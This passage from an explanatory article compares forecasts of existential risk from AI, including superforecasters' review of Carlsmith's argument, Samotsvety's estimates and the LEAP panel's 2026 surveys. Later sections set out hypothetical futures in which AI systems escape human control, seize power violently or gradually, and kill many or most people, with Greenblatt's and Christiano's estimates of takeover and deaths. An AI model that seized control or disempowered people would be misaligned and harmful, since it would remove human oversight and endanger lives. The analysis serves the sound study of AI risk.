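| 1. APS systems are possible and affordable | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| 3. Safe systems are much harder to build | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| 5. Permanent disempowerment | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
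| All six | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three premises. Multiplying their final medians gives a 42% chance that all three are true, twice Carlsmith's 21%. The chance that power-seeking AI does more than $1 trillion of damage by 2070 comes out at 10%, not far from Carlsmith's 14%. The superforecasters clearly don't regard powerful AI as hype or alignment as easy.

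The biggest disagreement is about premise 5. Carlsmith estimated a 40% chance that people would permanently lose control after such damage, while the superforecasters estimated 5%. Their low overall figure therefore depends heavily on confidence that people would regain control after a serious failure.

The forecasters also gave premise 6 a median probability of only 40%, so they thought the permanent disempowerment of nearly everyone would probably not be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith was reluctant to defer to them on this because it is largely an ethical question, and a good record of forecasting elections and wars doesn't qualify someone to settle it. A reader who shares their expectations but considers permanent disempowerment a catastrophe in itself would need an estimate higher than 1%, though how much higher is unclear. Multiplying the medians for the first five premises gives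 a 0.5% chance of disempowerment, while dividing the overall 1% by the 40% for premise 6 gives 2.5%. The results differ because each figure is a separate median.

These answers help show how much the definition of extinction explains the superforecasters' low figures. Their 0.38% in the tournament may be low partly because of the 5,000-person threshold. The answer for Carlsmith's outcome, which doesn't require anyone to die, was still only 1%, though the deadline was 30 years earlier.

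A second pair of questions allows a closer comparison. Hadshar reports that in a survey after the tournament, superforecasters gave a median estimate of 3% for human extinction by 2200, assuming AGI by 2070. Under the same assumption, Good Judgment's panel gave a 6% chance that humanity would either go extinct by 2200 or have its potential drastically curtailed through loss of control of AGI. The estimate for the broader outcome was twice as high, though some of the difference may come from the release of GPT-4 between the two surveys. The wording evidently matters, but these forecasters were not pessimistic in either survey.

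Individual estimates of existential catastrophe varied widely around the medians, from zero to 15% in the first round. The ten labelled AI experts also disagreed, with three giving 5% or more and four giving 0.04% or less.

An earlier set of reviewers, mostly philosophers and people working on AI safety, had disagreed even more. The philosopher David Thorstad assigned probabilities of 0.1% to premise 3 and 0.5% to premise 5, which brought his overall estimate to 0.00002%. Nate Soares of MIRI put the risk above 77%. Splitting the argument into premises showed where these reviewers disagreed but did not bring their estimates closer together.

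Carlsmith lowered the estimate only slightly in response to the superforecasters. Carlsmith did not find their written arguments very persuasive, doubted that their record on short-range questions was strong evidence that they could forecast 2070 well, and had already taken into account that many thoughtful people were less worried. But Carlsmith accepted that some reduction was necessary, because it would be inconsistent to treat higher numbers from the superforecasters as a reason for more worry without treating lower numbers as a reason for less.

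### Samotsvety's higher numbers

The main evidence that some people with good forecasting records see significant danger in AI comes from Samotsvety, a small team of forecasters. According to Samotsvety's *Team achievements*, the team came first in both 2020 and 2021 on INFER, a public forecasting platform, and in 2021 it beat the runner-up and the platform's professional forecasters by wide margins. On Good Judgment Open, the members with published scores had Brier penalties 18% to 37% below the median. Half of the 16 members listed are superforecasters themselves.

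In September 2022, eleven members answered questions about AI, and Eli Lifland, one of the team's founders, published the results in Samotsvety (2022):

| Question | All eleven | Five with weaker prior ties to effective altruism | Range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misaligned AI takeover by 2100, barring an earlier catastrophe | 25% | 14% | 3% to 91.5% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 38% | 23% | 4% to 98% |
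| AGI within 20 years | 32% | 26% | 10% to 70% |
| AGI by 2100 | 73% | 77% | 45% to 80% |

The 25% estimate is "barring pre-APS-AI catastrophe", meaning that forecasters were to assume no catastrophe strikes before Carlsmith's APS systems exist. This makes little difference unless such a catastrophe is likely. If it had a 10% chance and ruled out a later takeover, the unconditional figure would be 22.5%. The 38% depends on a much bigger assumption, that AGI arrives by 2070. The group's probability for that should lie between its 32% for the next 20 years and its 73% for 2100, so the 38% implies roughly a 12% to 28% chance that AGI arrives by 2070 and leads to an existential catastrophe.

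Neither figure is an estimate of extinction, and both cover different outcomes or dates from the superforecasters' review. But the two groups can be compared fairly directly on disempowerment by power-seeking AI by 2070. After discussing Carlsmith's report section by section over several weeks, nearly all of the team's members had given this at least 5%, and many had given it at least 10%. The superforecasters' answers to the same question imply between 0.5% and 2.5%. Both groups had good records and had studied the same argument, so neither forecasting skill nor ignorance of the case for worry can explain the difference.

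Samotsvety had more background in the subject than most forecasting teams. Most members had read the report, though those short of time had skimmed it or watched a presentation. About five had some expertise in AI. The team also overlapped with the effective altruism movement, partly because, as Lifland admits, it had recruited some strong forecasters through social connections.

To see how much this mattered, Lifland calculated separate results for the five forecasters who had not been highly engaged in the movement before they joined. Their combined estimate for a takeover was 14%, compared with 25% for the full group, so the overlap may account for a good part of the higher figure. The check is rough because Lifland dropped the highest and lowest answers before averaging, which would leave only three of the five, and because several members had become more involved in effective altruism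 since joining. Like surveys of safety specialists, it also cannot separate the effect of knowledge from that of self-selection.

Most superforecasters surveyed by researchers put the risk low, but a forecaster with a strong record can still give a high estimate. Eleven people who had chosen to work together are too few to show which view is more common among the best forecasters. Their estimates also varied widely, from 3% to 91.5%.

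A later exercise, Samotsvety (2024), asked about a smaller disaster in the near future. The group gave a 10% chance that AI would directly cause more than a million deaths in some single year of the next ten, behind war at 23% and natural pandemics at 22%. The threshold is about one eight-hundredth of the tournament's for a catastrophe. Individual answers again ran from 1% to 40%, and one forecaster reported swinging between 0.2% and 20%. The forecaster who said 40% was counting wars fought with AI, with this calculation:

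0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.40

The first term combines a 40% chance of superintelligence within ten years with a 70% chance of a million deaths if it arrives. The second term covers a world without superintelligence. Another forecaster wasn't sure whether such wars should count, so part of the spread may come from different readings of the question.

### The trouble with multiplying premises

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argues that estimates built like Carlsmith's tend to be too low, and calls the mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. *The multiple stage fallacy* gives the standard example, a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver before the 2016 US election. Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to survive to win the Republican nomination and gave each a 50% chance, for a combined chance of less than 2%. Once Trump had passed four of them, the same reasoning implied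 a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets put it at 74%.

Yudkowsky, quoted in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), argues that Silver probably judged the later stages using the opinion of Trump he had held at the start. A candidate who has survived four stages is stronger than he looked before the first. Similarly, someone estimating premise 5 should imagine a world where companies have already released dangerous systems and failed to heed the warnings, and should rate that world's ability to recover lower than today's.

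Reluctance to give high probabilities causes a separate problem. Someone who never gives a premise more than 80% can reach a combined probability of at most 26% with six premises and 7% with twelve, however strong the evidence. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* adds that people who have read about overconfidence are especially prone to this, because they have learned to distrust a probability of 90% even when it is justified.

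In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Lifland made a related complaint that the six premises describe what must go wrong and so encourage readers to look for a single point at which humanity escapes. Lifland would rather ask how the world could reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely, since escaping once may only postpone the problem. The participant called Teshi made much the same point about survival in the 2023 debate.

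Carlsmith had anticipated most of this. Multiplying is the correct way to find the probability that six things are all true, provided that each number really is conditional on the ones before. The danger lies in how people choose the numbers, and using fewer premises doesn't remove it. As Carlsmith put it in a comment on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, leaving a claim whole can hide how many separate things it depends on. The report's appendix also tries a version with three premises:

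0.65 × 0.35 × 0.20 = 0.046

This is again about 5%, but the match is weak evidence that the number of premises doesn't matter, because Carlsmith already had the longer version in mind and was trying to be consistent. Carlsmith also worried that the estimate might be too high, because the whole story seemed like "a very specific way things could go", and such visions of the future are usually wrong.

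The superforecasters' individual answers are a better test. More than half of the 21 gave an overall estimate that matched the product of their own six answers, and most of the others gave a higher one. Two gave far higher estimates. One forecaster's overall estimate was 15%, compared with a product of 0.4%, and another's was 5%, compared with a product of less than 0.01%.

The second forecaster gave 7%, 5% and 6% for the last three premises. If these were conditional probabilities, the overall figure would have to be far below 5%. They make much more sense as the chance of each event as judged today. In that case, the forecaster thought a trillion-dollar failure would lead to disempowerment about five times out of seven, but the table of medians counts this as 5%. This is the first mistake on Yudkowsky's list, and it would have made the superforecasters look more confident of a recovery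 than they were.

The bias therefore seems real, and a product of separate medians is unreliable. But the bias explains only part of the gap between the groups. The superforecasters' final medians multiply to 0.2%, and their overall estimate was five times that. Even the higher reading of their answers, 2.5%, is half the 5% that nearly all of Samotsvety's members gave to disempowerment by 2070.

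## The expert panel of 2025 and 2026

Most of the estimates from superforecasters and AI researchers date from 2023 or earlier. The best source of more recent opinions is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute launched in June 2025. The institute plans to survey the same experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month for at least three years. In the ninth survey (Wave 9), held in May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 5% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100.

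### Who is on the panel

Murphy and colleagues, who run the panel, looked for experts policymakers would probably consult about AI. The 339 who took part in the first three waves were 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. Ten of the computer scientists are among the 200 most cited authors in AI, and 20 of the industry group work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The panel also has 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public.

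The 2022 tournament and the 2023 debate sought experts who were already interested in existential risk, while AI Impacts sought published AI researchers in general. The institute chose LEAP's experts for their prominence, regardless of their views on extinction. It pays them $2,000 a year, plus prizes for accuracy, to answer five or six questions a month. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, while the median superforecaster spent 90 minutes for half the pay.

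Fewer than one in ten of the roughly 4,000 people on the institute's lists took part. Of the respondents to the first wave, 28% had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of the people invited. The institute defines such ties broadly and includes anyone whose work focuses on AI safety or global catastrophic risks. Staff of the top AI companies made up 8% of respondents but 18% of invitees.

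Murphy and colleagues corrected for this by giving less weight to people with ties to effective altruism and more to company staff. The correction did not meaningfully change the results of the first three waves. But those waves were about AI's progress, uses and social effects, and ties to effective altruism probably matter more for questions about catastrophe, as Samotsvety's results suggest. Even so, LEAP seems to depend less on that movement than the 2022 tournament, in which 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup.

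The panel's main advantage is that the same people answer each time. When the median changes between separate surveys, nobody can be sure whether people changed their minds or different people replied. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out that repeated questions to a fixed panel may help separate real changes of opinion from noise.

### What the panel expects from AI

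The institute repeated a question for the first time in Wave 8, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The question was how important AI will be by 2040, on a scale that Nate Silver devised for ranking technologies. Credit cards are at level 7 (a "technology of the decade"), electricity is at level 8 (a technology of the century), agriculture is at level 9 (a technology of the millennium), and the rise of humans is at level 10.

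The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares the answers that 264 experts and superforecasters gave on two occasions nine months apart. The average expert's expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the average superforecaster's from 7.50 to 7.89, so the gap between the two groups roughly halved, from 0.36 to 0.17. Most participants moved by less than one level. Fifteen per cent rose by more than that, and 11% fell by more, even though AI improved quickly over the period.

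The institute also asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists. To qualify as AGI, a commercially available system must outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation on at least 90% of that job's useful non-physical tasks, and cost no more than five times as much as a human. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave this an 80% chance. The median year was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters.

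It would be easy to take those years as the dates by which the groups give AGI an even chance. They are actually the answers to a conditional question, in which participants assumed that AGI would arrive before 2100. The experts' chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore closer to

0.80 × 0.50 = 40%

On the same assumption, the experts gave a 75% chance of AGI by 2065. Without that assumption, their estimate works out to 60% by 2065 and probably reaches 50% in the late 2050s.

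Superforecasters no longer seem to expect slower AI progress than experts do. They expected slightly less progress in the first three waves, but in Wave 8 their median date for an AI that succeeds at 80% of software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours or more was 2028, two years before the experts' date. Both groups may still expect too little progress. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that experts had recently underestimated AI progress and superforecasters had underestimated it even more. In 2022, many superforecasters dismissed AI progress as hype, which helped explain their low estimates of the risk. If they still give lower estimates than experts, there must be another explanation.

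### Catastrophe under slow and rapid progress

Wave 9 ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The institute asked for the probability of an AI catastrophe, with the same thresholds as in the 2022 tournament (10% of people, five years). Participants answered separately for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, AI in 2030 can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' medians for each scenario, and its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives their medians with no assumption about progress:

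| Assumption | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow progress by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress by 2030 | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| None | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |

The slow scenario describes only the years up to 2030, so the 2% in the top row is not a forecast for a world without powerful AI. AI could still surpass people at most kinds of work in 2045. This is probably why the choice of scenario matters less for later dates. The institute emphasises that rapid progress makes a catastrophe about five times as likely, which matches the medians for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 their ratio is more than twelve.

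In their written explanations, optimists and pessimists agreed that fast progress is more dangerous because it leaves governments and the public less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether harm would ever reach a tenth of humanity, since some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective laws first. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, but this did not count as restricting an initial release because Anthropic had already released them.

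The institute's summary of Wave 9 does not include the superforecasters' medians for catastrophe, or anyone's estimate of extinction or a permanent loss of control. Readers therefore can't tell from it whether the gap between experts and superforecasters on AI catastrophe has closed since 2022, or compare new extinction estimates with the tournament's 3% and 0.38%.

Extinction is a narrower outcome than catastrophe, so the experts' 5% for catastrophe is a rough ceiling on what they could consistently estimate for extinction. The ceiling is rough because a slow extinction, for example through falling birth rates, might not meet the five-year limit. If LEAP's experts thought extinction a quarter as likely as catastrophe, in line with the tournament experts' medians, they would put extinction by 2100 at a little over 1%. This is only a guess, because the two groups may disagree about how many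 catastrophes would end in extinction.

### Comparing the forecasts with 2022

The tournament's AI experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 12%. That estimate covers every way in which AI might develop, whereas LEAP's estimates of 10% for rapid progress and 2% for slow progress each assume one particular way. Comparing the 12% with either LEAP figure therefore doesn't show how much expert opinion has changed.

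To turn conditional forecasts into an overall one, multiply each by the probability of its scenario and add the results. Suppose that slow progress has a 70% chance, rapid progress has a 30% chance, and nothing else can happen. Then the probability of a catastrophe by 2100 is

0.70 × 2% + 0.30 × 10% = 4.4%

If the two scenarios swap probabilities, the overall risk is 7.6%. Two people can therefore accept the same conditional forecasts and still disagree about the overall risk, because they disagree about how fast AI will progress. Someone who decides that rapid progress has become more likely should raise their estimate of the overall risk, even if their view of how dangerous rapid progress would be hasn't changed.

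If slow and rapid progress were the only possible scenarios, the experts' overall 5% by 2100 would imply a 37.5% chance of rapid progress, because 2% + 0.375 × 8% = 5%. Their forecasts for 2030 and 2050 would imply about 24% and 25%. One person's consistent forecasts would imply the same chance for all three dates, but these are medians of separate questions, and the institute's scenarios for 2030 also include a moderate one between slow and rapid.

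The figure to compare with the tournament's 12% is therefore 5%, which is still more than twice the 2.13% that superforecasters gave in 2022. The lower figure is not good evidence that experts have become less worried, because the two groups included different experts, which could easily produce a difference of this size. For 2030 the estimates are almost the same, 0.35% in 2022 and 0.3% in 2026, though the 2026 respondents were considering a period only about half as long.

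The institute's own, looser comparison is between the experts' estimates of 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050 and Dario Amodei's 25%, which it presents as the chance of "human extinction" within a few decades rather than of a "catastrophic outcome". Amodei is clearly more worried than the median expert, but the figures don't show by how much.

The AI forecasting project that Harford cites belongs to the same institute. In September 2026, the median forecast from its four AI models was a 12.3% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, more than twice the experts' figure and almost the same as the tournament experts' in 2022. For 2050, the individual models' forecasts ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%.

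### The question about votes

One might weight the scenarios by the experts' own probabilities instead of invented ones. The white paper on LEAP's first three waves, released in November 2025, seemed to supply them. Murphy and colleagues wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of slow progress, which would leave 49% for the moderate scenario.

The institute had asked what percentage of LEAP's panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for the progress made by then. It had not asked how probable each scenario was, and a predicted share of the vote can be very different from a probability. Suppose an economist on the panel is sure that progress will be moderate, but expects a quarter of the panel to wrongly call it rapid. A programmer sees a 25% chance of progress so fast that everyone will call it rapid, and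 a 75% chance that nobody will. Both might answer 25%, though the economist gives rapid progress no chance.

A forum user named titotal described the problem in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. The white paper had mixed up the probability of rapid progress, the probability that panellists will say it has happened, and the percentage of panellists who will say so. Respondents had estimated the last of these, but the main text presented their answers as the probability of rapid progress, and a footnote presented them as a forecast of the panel's verdict.

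By early December 2025, the institute had corrected the wording. The white paper now says that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario, and the institute made the same change to *Introducing LEAP*, its launch post.

The institute asked about votes because no instrument measures whether AI progress has been "rapid", and it needed something it could check in 2030 to reward accurate answers. One of the white paper's authors defended using the panel's later judgement as a substitute for the truth, much as reciprocal scoring in the 2022 tournament used other people's forecasts. The method works best if most panellists will agree about what has happened. If they split, as they well might over a word like "rapid", a predicted vote share gives little information about what the forecaster expects AI to do.

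One critic also objected that the scenarios gave no suitable option to respondents who expected less progress than the slow one. Even in the slow scenario, AI by 2030 can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher and make coffee. The author replied that respondents only had to pick the closest match, and that some of them thought the slow scenario had already come true. People who disagree that much about what AI can do today will interpret "slow progress" differently when they forecast a catastrophe.

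If the vote shares are used as weights, the experts' overall forecast of 5% for 2100 implies a risk of about 4.4% in the moderate scenario, which lies between 2% and 10%, as it should. But many other weights would also give a plausible figure, so this result does not show that the vote shares are good estimates of the scenarios' probabilities.

The AGI question in Wave 8 also depends on a future vote by the panel, but the institute asked how likely it was that more than half would agree. The 80% is therefore a real probability, but of that vote and only indirectly of AGI. An expert who expects colleagues to keep denying that AGI exists should give a lower number than their own probability of AGI.

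### AI's share of the risk

The Forecasting Research Institute also asked about a catastrophe of the same size from any cause. The experts' median estimate of the probability by 2100 was 10% with no assumption about AI, and 15% if AI progress is rapid. For each respondent, the institute divided the risk from AI by the total risk. The experts' median share was about 67% in the rapid scenario and about 30% in the slow one.

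Subtracting the AI medians from the totals leaves five percentage points for all other dangers, both in the rapid scenario and overall. In the slow scenario, the risk from AI is 2%, or 30% of the total, which also leaves about five points. A difference between medians is only a rough guide, but the experts seem to think that faster AI progress would raise the risk from AI and leave the total risk from other dangers about the same.

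How respondents divided the risk between AI and other causes depends partly on definitions. Those who attributed most of the risk to AI argued that it is becoming involved in every route to catastrophe, so a disaster without it is hard to imagine. If a nuclear war starts after an AI system misreads a radar signal, one expert may blame AI and another nuclear weapons, so they could report different shares even if they agreed on every fact about the future.

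### Smaller disasters

Superforecasters were more pessimistic than experts about a much smaller kind of disaster. The institute asked whether, by the end of 2050, an event driven by AI would kill at least 50 people or cause at least $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster gave this a 70% chance, the median expert 62% and the median member of the public 35%.

Superforecasters and experts both gave an even chance that such an event, if it ever happens, will happen by 2035. For the experts, this implies an overall chance of about 31% by that year. Participants most often expected the cause to be a cyberattack or an error that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, such as a power grid, followed by military systems that use AI. Fewer expected transport accidents or the deliberate use of AI as a weapon.

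An AI catastrophe is defined as causing at least about 16 million times as many deaths as the smaller event requires. The experts' median forecasts for 2050 are 2% for the catastrophe and 62% for the smaller event, so they apparently think the world will very probably avoid a catastrophe even if AI causes a serious accident. The superforecasters gave the smaller event a 70% chance, so they don't think AI is harmless. Neither did the superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's report, who thought costly failures fairly likely but expected people to recover from them.

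Expecting a serious accident also doesn't seem to make people pessimistic about AI as a whole. In Wave 8, 70% of superforecasters thought AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years would be positive, compared with 58% of experts and 42% of the public. The public was the least hopeful about AI even though it was the least likely to expect a serious accident, so its doubts must come mainly from something else, perhaps AI's effects on everyday life. For instance, two-thirds of the public and 68% of experts expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, compared with only 51% of superforecasters.

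Wave 9 also covered the spread of authoritarian rule, a danger that need not kill anyone. China and Russia are the only two of the world's ten largest economies that the Economist Intelligence Unit, a research company, classifies as authoritarian. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert gives a roughly 25% chance that at least two of the other eight will join them by 2040. Experts who expected this argued that AI would strengthen surveillance, censorship and repression. Human governments would hold the power in that future, and people might still win it back.

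## Outcomes in which humans survive but lose control

A permanent AI takeover that leaves most people alive isn't extinction under the 2022 tournament's definition, but it counts the same as extinction in the February 2026 survey of AI safety specialists. Some people who expect such a takeover would not consider it a disaster.

### Lost potential and lost value

The usual definitions of an existential catastrophe come from the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord. Bostrom defines it as either the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth or "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". Ord shortens this to the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which includes extinction. In *The Precipice* (2020), he divides existential catastrophes into extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, and an "unrecoverable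 dystopia", in which civilisation survives but stays in a terrible form forever.

The word "potential" is hard to define. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023), a philosopher at Oxford, considers defining humanity's potential as the best future still open to it. Greaves tests this definition on a worldwide dictatorship that technology makes very hard to remove, with about a 1% chance that people will one day overthrow it. The best future is still possible, so humanity has lost none of its potential under this definition, but Greaves thinks the dictatorship should still count as an existential catastrophe.

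The alternative is to measure the loss in expected value, the average value of the possible futures weighted by their probabilities. To put invented numbers on the example, let a free future be worth 100, a future under the dictatorship 5, and immediate, painless extinction 0. Suppose that before the dictators took over, people could expect 60. Afterwards they can expect

0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 5 = 5.95

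The best possible future is worth 100 both before and after the event, but the expected value has fallen by 90%. Greaves would count an event as an existential catastrophe if it destroys a large fraction of the expected value, and thinks either 50% or 90% is a reasonable threshold. On this view, "potential" should be understood as expected value.

Greaves points out that an event people already think nearly certain can't be a catastrophe under this definition, because so little expected value is left to lose. Oddly, this means that someone with a very high p(doom) couldn't count doom as a catastrophe in this sense. If people had been 99% sure that the dictators would win, the expected value beforehand would have been only about 6.9, and the takeover would have lowered it by less than a seventh. Avoiding this result would require judging the event by the probabilities of an earlier time, when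 it still looked avoidable.

Disempowerment describes who is in charge, not how good the future is. Humans might permanently lose control to AI systems that then create a very good future. Greaves even accepts that, from an impartial point of view, other intelligent and sentient minds could replace humanity without a catastrophe. Conversely, a nuclear war that reduced the survivors to subsistence farming forever would be an existential catastrophe even if nobody took control from anyone else.

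Carlsmith gave a 95% chance that permanent human disempowerment by AI would be an existential catastrophe, while the superforecasters who reviewed the argument gave 40%.

### Five futures and the definitions that count them

After the Forecasting Research Institute published the results of the 2023 debate, Ryan Greenblatt described several futures that its definition of existential catastrophe would not cover, three of which make good test cases.

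In the first scenario, AI systems escape human control and violently take over the world. They kill hundreds of millions or billions of people, but many others survive. The AIs leave the survivors perhaps a billionth of all resources, which could still support a very large population because the AIs' economy eventually spreads far beyond Earth.

In the second scenario, the AIs kill all but a few hundred thousand people. They freeze some humans and make sure they could recreate a population if they wanted one. Later they decide to give humanity a moderate share of resources.

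The third future is peaceful. The AIs gain legal rights, compete in the economy, mostly respect people's property, and end up with nearly all power and wealth through their own work. They never have a reason to kill large numbers of people.

In a fourth case, humans lose control gradually rather than in a single takeover. Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that incremental AI progress could erode people's influence over the systems that run society until they can't regain it, even without a hostile AI or a single breakthrough. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does the work, they have less reason to serve people, and competition pushes each organisation to rely on AI even if nobody wants the overall result.

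*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. This could be a weakness, because if losing their jobs and political power led people to disrupt AI development, the loss of control might stall before it became permanent.

The fifth case is a permanent dictatorship by a few humans who use AI to watch and suppress everyone else.

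No study has ruled on these cases, so the entries below come from applying each definition literally.

| Future | Extinction (2022 tournament) | Catastrophe (2022 tournament, LEAP) | Extinction or collapse (2023 debate) | Extinction or disempowerment (AI Impacts, 2026 survey) | Catastrophe from power-seeking AI (Carlsmith) | Lost potential (Bostrom, Ord) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
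| Violent takeover, many survivors | No | If over 10% die within five years | No | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Near-extermination, later recovery | Only if fewer than 5,000 are left | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| AIs peacefully acquire nearly everything | No | No | No | Probably | Doubtful | Disputed |
| Gradual disempowerment | No | No | No | Yes | Doubtful | Probably |
| Permanent human dictatorship | No | No | No | Unclear | No | Yes |

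The 2023 debate's definition excludes all five of Greenblatt's futures, because it counts only extinction or a collapse that lasts a million years. In these futures the AIs' economy grows enormously, and the human population either never falls far enough to count or recovers. Even the death of more than 99.9% of humanity wouldn't count if the AIs later let the survivors multiply.

Carlsmith's definition fits the peaceful and gradual cases poorly because it requires AI systems to seek power in ways nobody intended and to do over $1 trillion of damage. The debate's separate question about severe harms would cover the dictatorship if the median person were miserable enough under it, but not the peaceful takeover, in which people live well.

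A member of the institute's team told Greenblatt that they had wanted a broader definition and had started closer to Ord's. After interviewing experts, they still had no satisfactory resolution criteria, the rules for deciding whether a forecast event has happened. They struggled to write them for "unrecoverable dystopia" and even more for the loss of humanity's potential. Their advisers on the concerned side thought that extinction and collapse would cover enough of the risk.

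In one of Greaves's examples, AI has made a dictatorship permanent, but only the dictators' inner circle knows this, and everyone else still hopes to overthrow the regime. This is an existential catastrophe that no panel of ordinary citizens could detect. The institute's definition has a similar difficulty, since nobody in 2100 can check what the economy will do over the next million years, but forecasters using it at least know what they are estimating.

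Greenblatt suggested asking whether the AIs in control could easily kill or torture humans if they wanted to. This replaces a judgement about value with one about power, which should be easier to observe. But AIs that people had deliberately and wisely chosen as their successors might also have that power. Greenblatt therefore added a second condition, which brings back some of the vagueness. It requires that either nobody intended these AIs to be successors or the people who chose them would regret the choice once they saw the results.

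### How far one person's number moves

Greenblatt thought that the debate's definition covered only about a quarter of the risk of existential catastrophe from AI takeover. Someone who agreed and put that risk at 40% would have answered the institute's question with 10%, which readers might have mistaken for optimism.

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt later explained why AIs that had taken over might let people live. Rapid industrial growth could kill everyone as a side effect, such as by boiling the oceans. But keeping people alive would probably delay that growth by less than a month, and would use less than a billionth of the resources the AIs could eventually reach. An AI that cared about humans even very slightly might therefore choose to keep them alive. Greenblatt thinks it about 85% likely that the AIs would have some such motive, and about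 70% likely that they would have it and that it would be enough.

After some adjustments, Greenblatt gives a 15% chance that industrial growth after a takeover causes extinction. AIs that actively want to kill people add 4%, and killing during the takeover itself adds 5%, for a total of about 25%. In the other 75% of cases, about 35% of people die on average, so the expected share of humanity killed is

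0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51

If AI takes over, humans have by definition lost control. In that case, a typical person has about an even chance of dying, and humanity has about a one-in-four chance of extinction.

Greenblatt's definition of takeover requires AIs to seize power. It therefore excludes a future in which they earn their wealth through honest trade, although Greenblatt had earlier listed that future as an existential catastrophe. The definition of "death" includes drastic changes to people's minds without their consent, such as rewiring everyone's brain to approve of the AI, so a planet full of altered people could count as extinction.

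Other people expect a takeover to kill nearly everyone. A commenter under the notes gave at most a 10–15% chance that AIs that took over would care about humans even a little. If AIs that don't care kill everyone by default, as Greenblatt also expects, a takeover would lead to extinction at least 85% of the time. This commenter would give nearly the same answer whether a survey asked about takeover or extinction. The wording matters most for people who expect AIs to take control and let humans live.

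In 2023, Paul Christiano estimated a 22% chance of an AI takeover, with 15% from AI systems that humans build and 7% from smarter ones that those systems build later. He defined a takeover as a world governed by AI systems that neither share human values nor care a lot about helping people. Such a future might kill nobody and might not even be terrible, but he expected it to be "pretty bad" on average.

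None of Christiano's 2023 figures is an estimate of extinction. The 20% for most humans dying referred to the death of more than half. The 46% for an irreversibly damaged future included 15 points for failures such as a permanent dystopia or people "driving ourselves crazy". It also included 9 points for deaths without a takeover, which Christiano labelled "additional extinction probability", later admitting that this was imprecise. (*How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?* gives 55% instead of 46%, which doesn't match Christiano's own sum.)

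Christiano also warned that his answer to the same question might be 33% one day and 66% another. One person who replied gave 31% to doom, 36% to a future that turns out fine, and 33% to futures that fit none of the categories, an option that hardly any survey offers.

By November 2026, Christiano had joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation and was much more alarmed. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports on a Toronto lecture in which Christiano spoke of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". In the takeover Christiano described, AI systems pursuing goals would "call the shots" as humans do today, and even a US president who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as an ordinary person trying to stop the US military. Christiano put the risk over those three years at "something like a coin flip" if AI development went on as fast as possible.

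A week later, in Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano put the risk of takeover within a year at "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and at significantly more than 10% if developers went ahead at full speed without precautions. He was giving a personal view, not the board's, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026).

All of these 2026 figures are for takeover. Christiano was much less specific about deaths, calling it "reasonably likely" that many people would die during a takeover or shortly afterwards. In Wells's subheading, a top researcher says that AI will probably kill most of us, but the closest statement Wells quotes is that an AI accident is the most likely cause of death for most people in the room. The most likely of many causes can still have a probability well below half. In 2023, Christiano expected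 most people to die in about half of takeovers. If that share still holds, a 50% chance of takeover implies about a 25% chance that most people die that way.

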